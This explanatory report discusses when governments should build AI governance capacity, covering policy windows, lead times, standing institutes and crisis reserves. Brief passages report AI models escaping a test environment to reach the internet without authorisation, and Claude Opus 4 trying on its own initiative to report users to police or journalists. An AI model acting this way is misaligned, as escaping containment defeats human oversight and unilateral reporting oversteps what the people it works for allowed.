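# When to Build AI Governance Capacity: Policy Windows, Lead Times and Preparation

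## What policy windows and governance capacity are

AI governance capacity is the people, institutions, information and legal powers that a government needs to make and carry out policy on artificial intelligence. It includes, for example, a government engineer who can read a developer's safety tests and the statute that entitles the engineer to see them. Governments mostly create such institutions in bursts, when public attention, a workable proposal and political will happen to coincide. Political scientists call such a period a policy window, a limited time in which a government can adopt measures that it couldn't adopt before and may not be able to adopt afterwards.

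A policy window may stay open for only a few months, while an expert institution can take years to build. A government has to write the law, find the money, appoint a head and hire specialists whom private firms also want. If it starts when the window opens, it may still be doing this work long after the window has closed. People who want AI governed well disagree about how to respond. Some would build expertise beforehand, some would keep plans and reserves for a crisis, some would pass the law first and find the staff later, and some would wait until they understand the technology better.

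### Kingdon's three streams

The standard theory of policy windows is the multiple streams framework, which the American political scientist John Kingdon set out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a book about how subjects reach the agenda of the US federal government. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that Kingdon treated problems, policies and politics as separate streams of activity, which can run in any order. He was arguing against the view that policy is made in a fixed sequence, in which officials identify a problem, civil servants work out the options and a minister picks the best one.

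The idea came from the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed in 1972. In this model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choosing move through an organisation more or less independently, and decisions happen when they meet. A solution can therefore exist before the problem it ends up solving. Kingdon added, in a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, that people often push solutions out of self-interest, for instance to keep a job or enlarge a unit.

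The problem stream holds the conditions that officials have come to regard as problems. Officials never have time for all of them, and a problem's size is a poor predictor of whether it gets attention. Much depends on framing. Cairney and Zahariadis note that over five decades people have treated tobacco as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a harmful but legal product, and as an epidemic. Framing can also determine which department is responsible. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, observes that an epidemic goes to the health department and a valuable commodity to trade and treasury officials. AI can also be framed in competing ways. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reports work by Schiff (2024) on social media and the US Congress, which found that public attention to AI drew legislators' attention when people were discussing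 economics, but not when they were discussing ethics.

In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. Kingdon described a "policy primeval soup" of researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts, in which ideas combine and recombine and go through something like natural selection. The proposals that survive tend to be ones that specialists think would work and find compatible with their values. They also tend to have a tolerable cost, and to be ones that the public, or the politically influential part of it, would tolerate and that elected politicians are likely to consider.

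Few proposals pass at the first attempt. Their proponents publish them, present them at hearings, revise them after criticism and propose them again. Kingdon called this process softening up and thought it often takes years, partly because audiences need time to get used to an idea. A pre-positioned proposal is a policy that its proponents have drafted and circulated in this way before the window in which they hope to see it adopted.

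The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, pressure from interest groups and politicians' sense of the national mood. These matter because politicians need a motive to act. A minister may accept that a problem is real and a proposal would work, but still see no reason to spend scarce parliamentary time on it.

Kingdon called the joining of the three streams "coupling", and he thought it usually needs help from policy entrepreneurs, the people or groups who invest time, money and reputation in getting a proposal adopted. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) describes their main task as showing that the solution they favour answers a problem people are already discussing. They also have to find a politician with a reason to take it up. Kingdon compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave, which suits Washington, where nobody controls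 all the conditions for policy change. In smaller political systems, one person may control more of them. Cairney cites the London congestion charge, where the mayor framed the problem and was also the politician an advocate would have had to convince.

Large technology companies may be another exception. Khanal and colleagues (2025), whose work Signé reviews, call them "super policy entrepreneurs" because they have the resources to promote problems, supply solutions and lobby for them all at once, and so have less need to wait for a window. On AI, a government with few analysts of its own will therefore choose among solutions that interested parties bring to it.

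### How windows open and close

A policy window opens when something changes in the problem stream or the politics stream. *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (Howlett 1998) collects the passages where Kingdon distinguishes the two. A problem window opens when a new problem captures officials' attention, perhaps after an accident. A political window opens with a new administration, a shift in legislative seats or a swing in the national mood. Changes in the policy stream do not open windows, so even an excellent proposal can wait a decade. Some windows open on schedule, as when a statute is due for renewal, and others follow an event such as an air crash. Howlett used Canadian parliamentary records to test how common scheduled and unscheduled windows were relative to each other.

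How a policy window opens affects how advocates need to present a proposal they have already prepared. After an accident, the proposal has to look like a remedy for that accident. A newly elected government is more willing to start from a solution it already likes and find a problem that justifies it. A bill to inspect AI developers might therefore need to be presented very differently after a cyberattack than after an election fought over jobs.

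The Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a guide for campaigners, gives several reasons why windows close, which go back to Kingdon. People may believe that they have dealt with the problem, or lose hope of getting anything through. The crisis may pass, a key official may move on, or no single proposal may emerge. Even a weak law can close a window, because everyone involved can say that they have acted.

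The European Union's initiative on global health shows a policy window opening and then closing. *Global health in the European Union* (Aluttis, Krafft and Brand, 2014) traces the initiative to the SARS epidemic of 2003, a focusing event that led to the creation of a European disease-control centre and helped one commissioner put globalisation and health on the agenda. In 2010, more than 300 people attended a conference in Brussels, the European Commission published a policy framework, and ministers of the member states endorsed it. The Commission also promised a "Programme for action", but by July 2013 it had postponed that programme indefinitely.

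Aluttis and colleagues give two reasons. The financial crisis had turned attention to economic recovery, and the health specialists had never agreed on what they wanted. Some wanted aid to poor countries, while others wanted protection against shared threats. The Commission had declined to settle on a definition, which let everyone sign but left little that was specific enough to adopt. This is a single case, and Aluttis and colleagues applied Kingdon's theory to it after the event, so it illustrates the mechanism better than it tests it. Cairney and Zahariadis go further and argue that most windows close before anyone has used them. That is plausible, but unused windows are hard to count because they leave little for researchers to find.

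Kingdon said less about the long periods between windows, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones addressed in 1993 with punctuated equilibrium theory. They argued that policy in most fields barely changes for years because a small circle of insiders controls both the accepted definition of the issue and access to the institutions that decide it. They called this a policy monopoly. Policy changes in a burst when outsiders break the monopoly, often by taking the issue to a different court, committee or level of government. These bursts tend to create new institutions, which then shape the field until the next one.

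The economist Anthony Downs described the public's side of the pattern in a 1972 essay on environmental politics. In his "issue-attention cycle", the public discovers a problem with alarm and enthusiasm, gradually realises what a solution would cost, and loses interest. Advocates of a new AI agency should expect to face its costs at about the time public enthusiasm fades. But Downs also noticed that bodies founded during the enthusiastic phase usually outlast it and continue to have some effect.

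Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, visible harms such as oil spills and earthquakes that the public and officials learn about at nearly the same time. In Signé's summary, Birkland found in 1998 that such events do not automatically open policy windows. Their effect depends on how clear the causes and harms are, how interested the public already is in the field, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. A serious AI accident might change little if its cause were disputed and no organised groups were ready to respond.

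### Why "too late" is a claim about ideas

The part of Kingdon's theory most relevant to preparation is his claim that when the window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch", because a proposal must by then have gone through its rounds of discussion and revision. Softening up has to come first because it takes years, while attention moves on in weeks or months.

A government can take a shortcut by importing a proposal that another country or an international body has already softened. Cairney warns against expecting too much from this, because most countries agreed to the same measures in the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, but implementation has been highly uneven and in some countries almost non-existent. In a deep enough crisis, policymakers may also skip the usual tests of feasibility altogether. But fast responses can fail. *The COVID-19 exams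 fiasco across the UK* describes two windows that opened in quick succession in 2020, after the pandemic had stopped school examinations. Both times, policymakers responded quickly to events outside their control, and their solution failed to resolve the problem.

A window can also close while an idea is still too vague to use. Cairney's example is "prevention" policy in the United Kingdom, where politicians were enthusiastic about intervening earlier in people's lives but hardly discussed how public services would do it. Herweg and colleagues, in work that Signé describes, allow for this by separating an agenda window, which yields a proposal, from a decision window, in which politicians assemble the votes to pass it. Øvald (2024) revised their scheme, arguing that the agenda window produces only a commitment to act and that the bargaining comes later.

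All of this concerns ideas and texts. Kingdon built the framework to explain how subjects get onto an agenda, and DeLeo and colleagues treat its use for implementation as a later extension. When a window closes, the willingness to decide is lost. But a legislature with a good text and a majority can decide before any inspectors are in place, so Kingdon's sentence does not by itself show that a government must hire its AI experts before the window opens.

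One argument for building capacity before a window opens is that somebody in government has to judge the proposals while it is open and adapt them to the event that opened it. An official who is new to the subject will do this badly or rely on whoever supplies a draft. Another argument draws on Downs. If money and attention decline after the vote, an agency that has yet to hire its staff may never do so.

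The opposing argument is also reasonable, since governments very often fund staff because a window has opened. The European disease-control centre was created after SARS, and few finance ministers would have seen the need for it before then. Specialists also have to be paid every year, even when no window opens, and their skills become outdated, whereas a draft bill costs almost nothing to keep, though it may need revision. The loss of capacity's value over time, whether through outdated skills, departing staff or budget cuts, is called depreciation.

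### Governance capacity and its parts

The strength of these arguments depends on which kind of capacity they concern. In *Policy capacity* (2015), Xun Wu, M. Ramesh and Michael Howlett define policy capacity as the skills and resources that governments need to perform their policy functions. Their widely used breakdown divides the skills into analytical, operational and political.

Analytical skill is the ability to find out what is happening and judge what a policy option would do about it. In AI policy, that includes designing a test of a model or working out whether a developer's test result supports the developer's conclusion. Operational skill is the ability to carry out decisions, which includes running inspections, keeping confidential technical data secure and issuing orders that survive an appeal. Political skill is the ability to win and keep support from ministers, legislators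 and the firms that the agency oversees. An agency without political skill is at risk when budgets are tight, even if its analysts are good.

Wu, Ramesh and Howlett look for each skill at three levels: the individual, the organisation, and the wider system of government and society. This gives a framework of nine cells, and its point is that strength in one cell does not make up for a gap in another. A ministry might employ an excellent analyst of AI systems but have no procedure for getting the analyst's memos to the people who make decisions. Or it might have good procedures in a country whose universities train hardly anyone to follow them.

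In this report, governance capacity includes a public body's skills, its mandate (legal authority and assigned duties) and its access to information, much of which private companies hold. Without a legal right to that information, even very good analysts can rely only on what companies choose to publish. Standing capacity is a body that is staffed and working before any particular need arises. Reserve capacity consists of people and plans that a government arranges in advance and uses only when needed, such as a list of vetted outside experts with contracts already signed.

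### An invented inspectorate

Some of these parts take longer to build than others. Suppose a country has no AI regulator, and a serious incident opens a policy window that lasts nine months. Ministers want an inspectorate with the power to examine advanced AI systems. The durations below are invented to show how the parts fit together.

| Part | Work to do | Months | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|
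| Legal text | Draft, consult, revise | 12 from scratch, 2 from a ready draft | Any time |
| Legal text | Debate and vote | 5 | When the text is ready |
| Institution | Set up budget, offices, secure computers and procedures | 12 | After the vote |
| Staff | Appoint a head (4), recruit and vet inspectors (6), train them (12) | 22 | After the vote |

This example illustrates Kingdon's point. Without a draft, the law would need 12 + 5 = 17 months, but the window closes after nine, so there is no inspectorate. With a proposal prepared in advance, the law passes in month 7, before the window closes.

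The draft helped the law pass before the window closed, but it did not shorten the training, and the inspectorate cannot yet inspect anything. Its lead time, the time from the decision to build it until it can do its work, extends well past the vote. If the law passes in month L, and the institution and the staff then need I and S months in parallel, work begins in month L + max(I, S). Here that is month 7 + 22 = 29, twenty months after the window has closed.

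If another department already employs enough trained people, and they can transfer one month after the new head arrives, S falls from 22 to 5. The starting date moves to 7 + 12 = month 19, ten months sooner, and setting up the institution is now the slowest part. Hiring more people in advance would not bring the date forward. To go faster, the government would need an office with a budget, secure computers and working procedures before the law passed. That is a larger request to put to a finance ministry when there is no crisis to justify it.

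The law would still miss the window if there were trained people but no draft. But those people could have written the draft in the years before the window opened, which is one reason the claim about ideas and the claim about people are hard to separate in practice, even though the arguments for them differ.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Long lead times are a reason to start early, but David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the classic account of why that is hard. While a technology is young, a government can change its course cheaply but does not know which effects will matter. By the time the effects are clear, firms and users have adapted to the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example is an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which considered the most serious problem to be the dust that cars threw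 up from untarred roads. Dust was a real and visible nuisance, but the commissioners could not have foreseen how cars would change cities.

Problem windows make the dilemma worse because they tend to open once a harm has become visible, which is when control is hardest. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up soon and are easy to reverse, rather than guess early or give up.

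The parts of the invented inspectorate differ by that standard. A detailed statute fixes definitions and thresholds that a legislature may not revisit until the next window. A small team of analysts commits the government to much less, and its work reduces the ignorance that makes early rules risky, which is a reason to build analytical skill before writing detailed law. The dilemma remains, though, because whoever hires the team still has to guess which skills will be useful. If the royal commission had founded a motor inspectorate, it might well have guessed wrong and hired experts on dust.

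## The case for building standing capacity first

*Radical Optionality* (2026) contains the fullest argument for hiring analysts before writing detailed law. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI for now, while building the staff, information and legal powers they would need to regulate it well later. "Optionality" refers to the range of responses still open to a government. The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit to widen that range.

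### From long lead times to acting now

The argument rests on four assumptions. First, there is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Second, nobody can say with confidence what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. Third, a technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight. Fourth, the institutions to provide that oversight take years to build.

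In an earlier preview of the essay, Winter and Bullock listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. Dropping it made the case for capacity easier to accept, since people who expect AI to do great harm also have reason to want a government that understands it. But a similar assumption still supports their argument for restraint in making rules. In the published essay, they reject the precautionary principle, which in its strict form would make developers prove that a technology is safe before they build it. One of their reasons is that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. A reader who doubts that this will hold for AI could accept the case for hiring and still want strict rules now.

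Suppose that building governance capacity takes L years, and that a measured response would still work for T years after a danger becomes plain. Waiting for proof is safe only if L is no longer than T. If L were four years and T one year, a government would have to start at least three years before the proof arrived. Winter and Bullock think T could be short, because AI systems already write much of the code for their successors and progress may speed up further. Much of their case also depends on L running to years, which they assert but do not measure.

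Kingdon's policy window closes when politicians lose the will to act, whereas T runs out when the available remedies can no longer keep up with the technology. A government could therefore have plenty of political will but no time left, or plenty of time but no political will.

Winter and Bullock also argue that even people who dislike regulation should want a prepared government, because an unprepared one facing a frightened public is likely to regulate harshly and badly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a similar point about nuclear power in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025). The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor killed nobody, yet after it and the Chernobyl disaster the United States approved no new reactors for more than thirty years. The comparison is awkward, though, because the United States already had a specialist nuclear regulator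 in 1979, and its expertise did not prevent the backlash.

Winter and Bullock are willing to spend so much because of the stakes. They reason that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing, a 5 per cent chance of improving the most important transition in history justifies the money many times over. The arithmetic is sound, since spending $100 million with a 5 per cent chance of success breaks even if success is worth $2 billion, which is tiny next to the value of an industrial revolution. But the same reasoning would justify almost any policy with a small chance of doing good and none of doing harm, so it doesn't help a government choose between an AI testing team and better defences against pandemics. Winter and Bullock would also use political capital almost without limit, and a government can't borrow that as it borrows money.

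### What it costs, and who pays

Most of the proposed measures concern people and information. Winter and Bullock want governments to hire more specialists than today's rules require, so a team is ready if a model turns out to be dangerous. Developers would report sensitive safety information to a government office and publish the rest. Audits would follow once reporting worked. Governments would also test models, protect employees who warn them of serious risks, and help companies prevent the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI system.

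Where a law needs a technical definition, Winter and Bullock would let a regulator set and update it. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If SB 1047 had become law, legislators would have had to pass another bill to change the threshold.

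Winter and Bullock claim that such measures would cost taxpayers money but have a negligible effect on innovation. Their best example is a reporting rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed under President Biden. It would have required developers of the most advanced systems to report their safety test results and how they protected their model weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

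Sending safety information takes a developer little effort, but sharing it can carry legal and reputational risks. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* mentions a leading developer whose lawyers reportedly advised against working with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because doing so might expose the company to liability or regulation. Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing that its Claude Opus 4 model, when prompted to take initiative, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to outsiders such as the police or journalists. Later tests found similar behaviour in several other companies' models. A disclosure duty that applied to every developer would reduce the reputational risk, since a company would no longer gain by keeping quiet, but it would do little about liability.

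Winter and Bullock concede that overly onerous reporting could harm innovation and that audits would burden companies more than reports. Their claim about who pays is convincing for government salaries and laboratories. It is also plausible for reporting duties, but that depends on how officials write the rule and what they are allowed to do with the information they collect.

### How advocates used the ChatGPT window

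Political experience is another reason to start with institutions. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), policy researcher Anton Leicht looked back at the policy window that opened when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. He thought AI safety advocates had used too much of it to push for premature regulation, asking legislators to restrict systems that did not yet exist, such as models that could help with large cyberattacks or escape their users' control.

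Leicht thought this had damaged the advocates' position. To win support for strict rules, they had to describe vivid dangers, and politicians remembered the dangers better than the caveats. Some politicians overestimated the urgency of the risk from AI-designed pathogens, and when evidence suggested that the current risk was limited, the advocates lost credibility. Regulation also created paperwork immediately, while its benefits lay in the future. And the fight over SB 1047 united opponents who would be quicker to organise next time.

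Leicht thinks the AI safety institutes that several governments founded in the same period did better. They gathered expertise and won broad respect, and few interests organised against them because founding an institute does not oblige companies to do anything. Trouble tended to start when a government tied an institute to something more contentious. Leicht would have used more of the window to fund these institutes, put them into statute and protect them, so that their advice would carry weight in the next window.

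This advice assumes that another policy window will open, with clearer evidence. Leicht accepted that the advice is less persuasive if AI risks jump suddenly instead of growing in steps. In his view, advocates who believed the first window was their only chance should have pushed harder for binding rules.

Events since Leicht wrote in December 2024 have supported parts of the argument. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, a lighter law than SB 1047 that requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The defeat of SB 1047 therefore did less lasting damage than Leicht feared, although a milder law is also what we would expect to pass if Leicht is right. The tangible warning signs have begun to appear too. CNAS notes that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment and gaining unauthorised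 access to the internet.

Leicht's confidence in the institutes has held up less well, at least in the United States. By November 2026, the national institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

### Shared support, different purposes

CNAS reached similar conclusions five months before Winter and Bullock's essay. It wants the US government to develop situational awareness (knowing what new AI systems can do), policy agility (being able to change rules quickly) and incident response. Its argument about lead times also applies beyond AI agencies, because if new models are about to make cyberattacks or biological weapons easier, the most useful response may be stronger infrastructure and biodefence, which also take time to build.

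*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* put the cost of awareness at $59.2 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI was receiving $10–20 million, while its British counterpart had $88 million for the 2026 financial year. More money would help with recruitment but would not be enough, because the best-paid job in the relevant US budget line paid $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for evaluation work.

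CNAS is more cautious about reporting than Winter and Bullock. It would keep information-sharing voluntary and have officials plan a mandatory scheme in case companies stop cooperating. This is easier to enact, but it is hard to tell when companies have stopped cooperating, because a government that relies on volunteered information may never learn what a company withheld. CNAS also proposes whistleblower protections, which would help but depend on an employee being willing to come forward.

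Some on the political right also argue for in-house expertise. Mahmood (2026) wrote *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. The paper criticizes the federal government for failing to foresee problems that a small team could have predicted from public trends, such as the energy shortage that now constrains the AI industry. It recommends giving CAISI $50–100 million a year. CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time staff and no regular annual appropriation.

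Mahmood also cites the US Tech Force, a federal scheme to place 1,000 technologists in agencies for one or two years. It drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, so government pay evidently doesn't deter everyone. But an expression of interest is not an application, and probably few of these people can test the most advanced models.

These staff would do rather different work from what safety advocates have in mind. Mahmood wants them to test models for national security risks, but also to speed up the government's own use of AI, find regulations to remove before they hold the industry back, and oppose foreign rules such as the EU AI Act. This breadth helps when a proposal needs votes. A Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced the bill to put CAISI into law, which a House committee advanced in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House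 Science*, 2026). But safety advocates who help create such a team can't count on it doing safety work.

Broad support has also been slow to lead to funding. Winter and Bullock observe that hardly anyone publicly opposes more government testing, yet bills to set up a federal testing regime have had no serious chance of passing. Leicht counted the low resistance to the institutes in their favour, but it may partly mean that few politicians care enough about the institutes to fight for their budgets.

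Even proposals to leave most oversight to private bodies require some public expertise. The policy writer Dean Ball, and separately the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, have proposed having private regulators supervise developers. A government office would still have to judge whether those regulators were competent. In *Import AI 456*, Clark (2026) later presented radical optionality as a "third way" between regulating and not regulating.

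People use the related term "anticipatory governance" for different things. Winter and Bullock use it to mean predicting where a technology is going and regulating in advance, which they think governments do badly. Their example is a 1992 US law on home audio taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. The OECD's *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies* defines the term more broadly, with five elements: shared values, strategic intelligence, early involvement of the people affected, agile regulation and international cooperation. Strategic intelligence includes tracking AI incidents. Agile regulation includes "sandboxes", in which firms try out products under temporary legal arrangements while regulators learn from the results.

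Winter and Bullock could accept most of this. But the OECD framework does not specify when binding rules should begin, and it helps a government only if its staff can do the monitoring.

### Analysts without powers

In the United States, government experts have needed companies' consent to access AI systems. As of November 2025, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave the American and British institutes early access to their flagship models. The documents that Google and xAI published with their latest models did not explicitly mention sharing information with the government.

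Washington has continued to rely on voluntary arrangements. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not release it publicly, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The following month, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

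Voluntary testing has had some success. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both said that the two institutes had helped them find ways users could get round their models' safeguards. But these companies had chosen to cooperate, and an institute without powers has the least influence over a developer that refuses.

Options can also expire while analysts are still studying them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development as hardware spreads, algorithms improve and developers release dangerous models. Nobody may be able to tell when governments have lost that ability, so Barnett recommends acting early to keep restraint possible, at a fairly small cost today. A well-staffed institute could document these changes without being able to stop any of them. Winter and Bullock's plan to protect model weights addresses theft, but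 not the spread of hardware or a developer's decision to release a model.

Stronger powers carry a risk of abuse. Bullock (2026) acknowledges that libertarians may expect a government that builds capacity to find reasons to use it, even if it promises restraint. Winter and Bullock would rely on elected politicians to oversee the agencies, and they deliberately left broader emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite a dispute in which, in their view, the US Department of War appeared to misuse such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Leaving these powers out is prudent, but it means that in an emergency the government would have its experts and information ready and might still have to ask the legislature for the authority to act.

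### Hiring the wrong experts

A government that hires early may still make mistakes, as the royal commission did about dust. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, argues that new institutions are hard to change once they exist, and that their make-up will constrain or catalyse later AI policy. When circumstances change unexpectedly, governments often turn to existing institutions because that is quicker than building new ones. Building an institution early therefore makes both the institution and its founders' mistakes more likely to matter.

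Specialists' forecasts have been a poor guide to which skills a government will need. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* recounts that in 2022, experts and forecasters gave an AI system a 2.3 to 8.6 per cent chance of winning gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a Google system went on to win it. In another survey, most virologists expected no model to surpass a top team at troubleshooting laboratory work until after 2030, but by 2025 an OpenAI model had matched top-tier virologists.

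One remedy is to hire people with general skills in measurement and testing and give them a broad mandate. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly recommends arrangements that would hold up across very different technological futures. But a small team can take on too many tasks. Mahmood lists fifteen that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan gave CAISI to lead or support, from testing Chinese models for political bias to helping run a hackathon. That is about one task for every two staff members.

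Mahmood wants Congress to write CAISI's main roles into law and forbid it to work on diversity programmes, while leaving it room to take on new roles. Leicht also wanted statutory protection for the institutes. A statute makes it harder for a new administration to redirect the staff for political reasons, but if it defines their work too narrowly, it also makes it harder for a director to reassign them when the technology changes.

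## The case for crisis plans and reserves

Some people in AI policy doubt that governments will build much capacity, or accept strict rules, in normal times. They expect major change only after a serious AI incident frightens voters and politicians, and they want proposals, relationships and experts to be ready when one happens. This preparation requires less money from a finance ministry than a permanent office does, because the government pays most of the experts only when it calls on them.

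### From deadlock to crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that binding international agreement on the most advanced AI is nearly impossible at present. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has little reason to accept limits from abroad. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Smaller countries worry about losing access to the technology, and private companies hold most of the information that an international regulator would need. Because these are conflicts of interest, better-designed summits would not resolve them.

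A crisis could change this by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation. Governments would have to decide quickly, and those who normally block agreements would find it harder to do so. Wilkinson and colleagues don't think every crisis has this effect. After comparing the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, they conclude that the prospects for cooperation are best when the problem is undeniable and the harm falls on all the major powers alike. It also helps if the affected sector has trusted experts and a body through which governments already coordinate.

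Many plausible AI crises would fail this test. If a model built in the United States or China caused serious harm abroad, other governments would have somebody to blame, and investigators might need months to determine whether the model, a user or a hacker was responsible. A sudden failure at an AI provider that banks everywhere depended on would come closer to passing. The argument from deadlock to crisis is therefore stronger for some kinds of accident than for AI crises in general.

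### Treaties and powers prepared in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft "off-the-shelf" treaties that they could adopt quickly after a shock. Their model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigeration. A full US-led draft had existed for years before an agreement became politically possible.

An AI treaty of this kind would have a fixed core that sets out its scope, main obligations and general approach to compliance. Negotiators could then add modules to suit the crisis, for example on biological weapons or financial systems. Governments would also agree beforehand on "red lines", unacceptable risks that would trigger particular responses, such as a duty to report a threat. They could settle the wording without committing to adopt it, and leave the hardest questions about enforcement and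 sovereignty until later.

That makes a draft easier to agree on but less useful. China would still object to inspections when the crisis came, and negotiators would have to deal with that objection under pressure. The Kigali negotiators were also amending a treaty that already had members, meetings and procedures, an advantage that AI negotiators lack. A dormant AI treaty would probably save time on definitions and reporting duties, but much less on verification.

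Wilkinson and colleagues would give AI safety institutes a formal role in crises at the national level, with the money and political access it requires. Governments would also write contingency powers that took effect automatically when defined conditions were met. Officials could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict an AI system's operation and alert other countries. Courts and transparency rules would limit these powers. Developers would build in ways to shut their systems down, and the international network of institutes would host rapid-response teams.

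This would supply the emergency powers that Winter and Bullock left out of their plan, but the trigger is hard to write. A vague one, such as "serious loss of control", invites disputes and abuse. A precise one, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, is easier to apply, but it might take effect too late or miss an unexpected kind of crisis. One compromise would be to let a vague trigger activate mild powers, such as demands for data, and require a vote or a court order for anything stronger.

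### Relationships and runbooks

Advocates outside government have no powers of their own to prepare for use in a crisis, so their influence depends on whether officials listen to them. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a post by Sherman on AI crises, says that American researchers and think tanks have already produced much of the necessary policy work but lack a way to get it to the right people in the first days of a crisis.

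Sherman suggests getting to know the congressional staff who draft bills, since members of Congress tend to consult people they already trust before outside experts. Proposals should be short enough to anchor a negotiation and sound enough to withstand technical scrutiny. Advocates should also circulate their account of the problem early, because after an incident everybody will want an explanation and the AI industry will have one ready. Sherman counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists.

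Sherman presents all this as a hypothesis to test and acknowledges an important weakness. In the three past crises the post cites, the laws that passed grew out of relationships inside government. These cases may show that officials should prepare, but they are weak evidence that outsiders can gain influence in the same way.

Some advocates want each AI policy organisation to keep a runbook, a list of specific tasks that its staff would begin as soon as AI became the most important issue in politics. They compare that moment to February 2020, just before COVID-19 dominated public life. Without a runbook, staff usually plan to fly to Washington and try to talk to everyone they know. A runbook would cover the one to three crises the organisation considers most likely, and staff would revise it about twice a year. For each crisis, it might list whom to call, which draft to send them and who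 will speak to journalists.

Much of a runbook's value comes from working backwards from each task to the preparation it requires. If the first tasks are to brief the senior staff of a congressional committee and send them a two-page bill, someone must already have met the staff and written the bill. Any task the organisation couldn't carry out today is a gap to fill. Filling these gaps is useful even if the predicted crisis never happens, because another one would probably involve many of the same committees and officials.

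An organisation that declares an emergency too early loses credibility, and may make officials less willing to listen to other groups as well. Suppose that such a false alarm does harm C, that acting promptly in a real crisis brings benefit B, and that the probability of a real crisis is p. Acting is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that p must exceed C / (B + C). If B is four times C, the threshold is 20 per cent. For quiet tasks such as updating a draft or phoning a contact, C is close to zero, so staff can start them on much weaker evidence.

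Advocates of runbooks tend to think that social pressure will make people act too late more often than too early. That is plausible, but if so, a runbook will do little good unless the people who write it decide beforehand what evidence would make them start using it.

### A reserve of experts

Governments would also need technical staff during a crisis. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, sets out how to find them in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025). It reports that most of the relevant experts work outside government, including hundreds at companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The government might need them within days, but even its faster hiring routes take three to six months.

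IAPS prefers a reserve to a large permanent staff for this purpose. Paying hundreds of specialists competitive salaries would be very expensive, and federal pay limits would probably prevent it anyway. Reservists would also keep their skills current in their ordinary jobs, at no cost to the government. Officials could call up different specialists for a cyberattack than for a biological threat.

Its main proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. The government would recruit members from companies, universities and non-profit organisations, and complete their security clearances before any crisis. Members would train together, perhaps twice a year, because former officials warned IAPS that civilian reserves are prone to confusion about who is in charge. During a crisis they would become Special Government Employees, temporary federal staff who can serve up to 130 days a year under somewhat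 lighter conflict-of-interest rules.

A simpler option is the "zero-hour" contract. The government would clear experts in advance and keep them available, but pay them only for the hours they worked. The federal disaster agency already similarly arranges contracts for goods and services before disasters.

IAPS also wants agencies to accept each other's clearances, use interim ones more often and apply more consistent rules on past drug use. Each new Top Secret clearance costs an agency more than $5,000, so clearing 200 reservists would cost a little over $1 million. That is a low cost for being prepared for a crisis, but clearances can lapse. Contractors, for instance, need a new one if they have gone more than 24 months without access to classified information. These reforms also wouldn't help the many AI experts in the United States who can't get a clearance because they aren't citizens.

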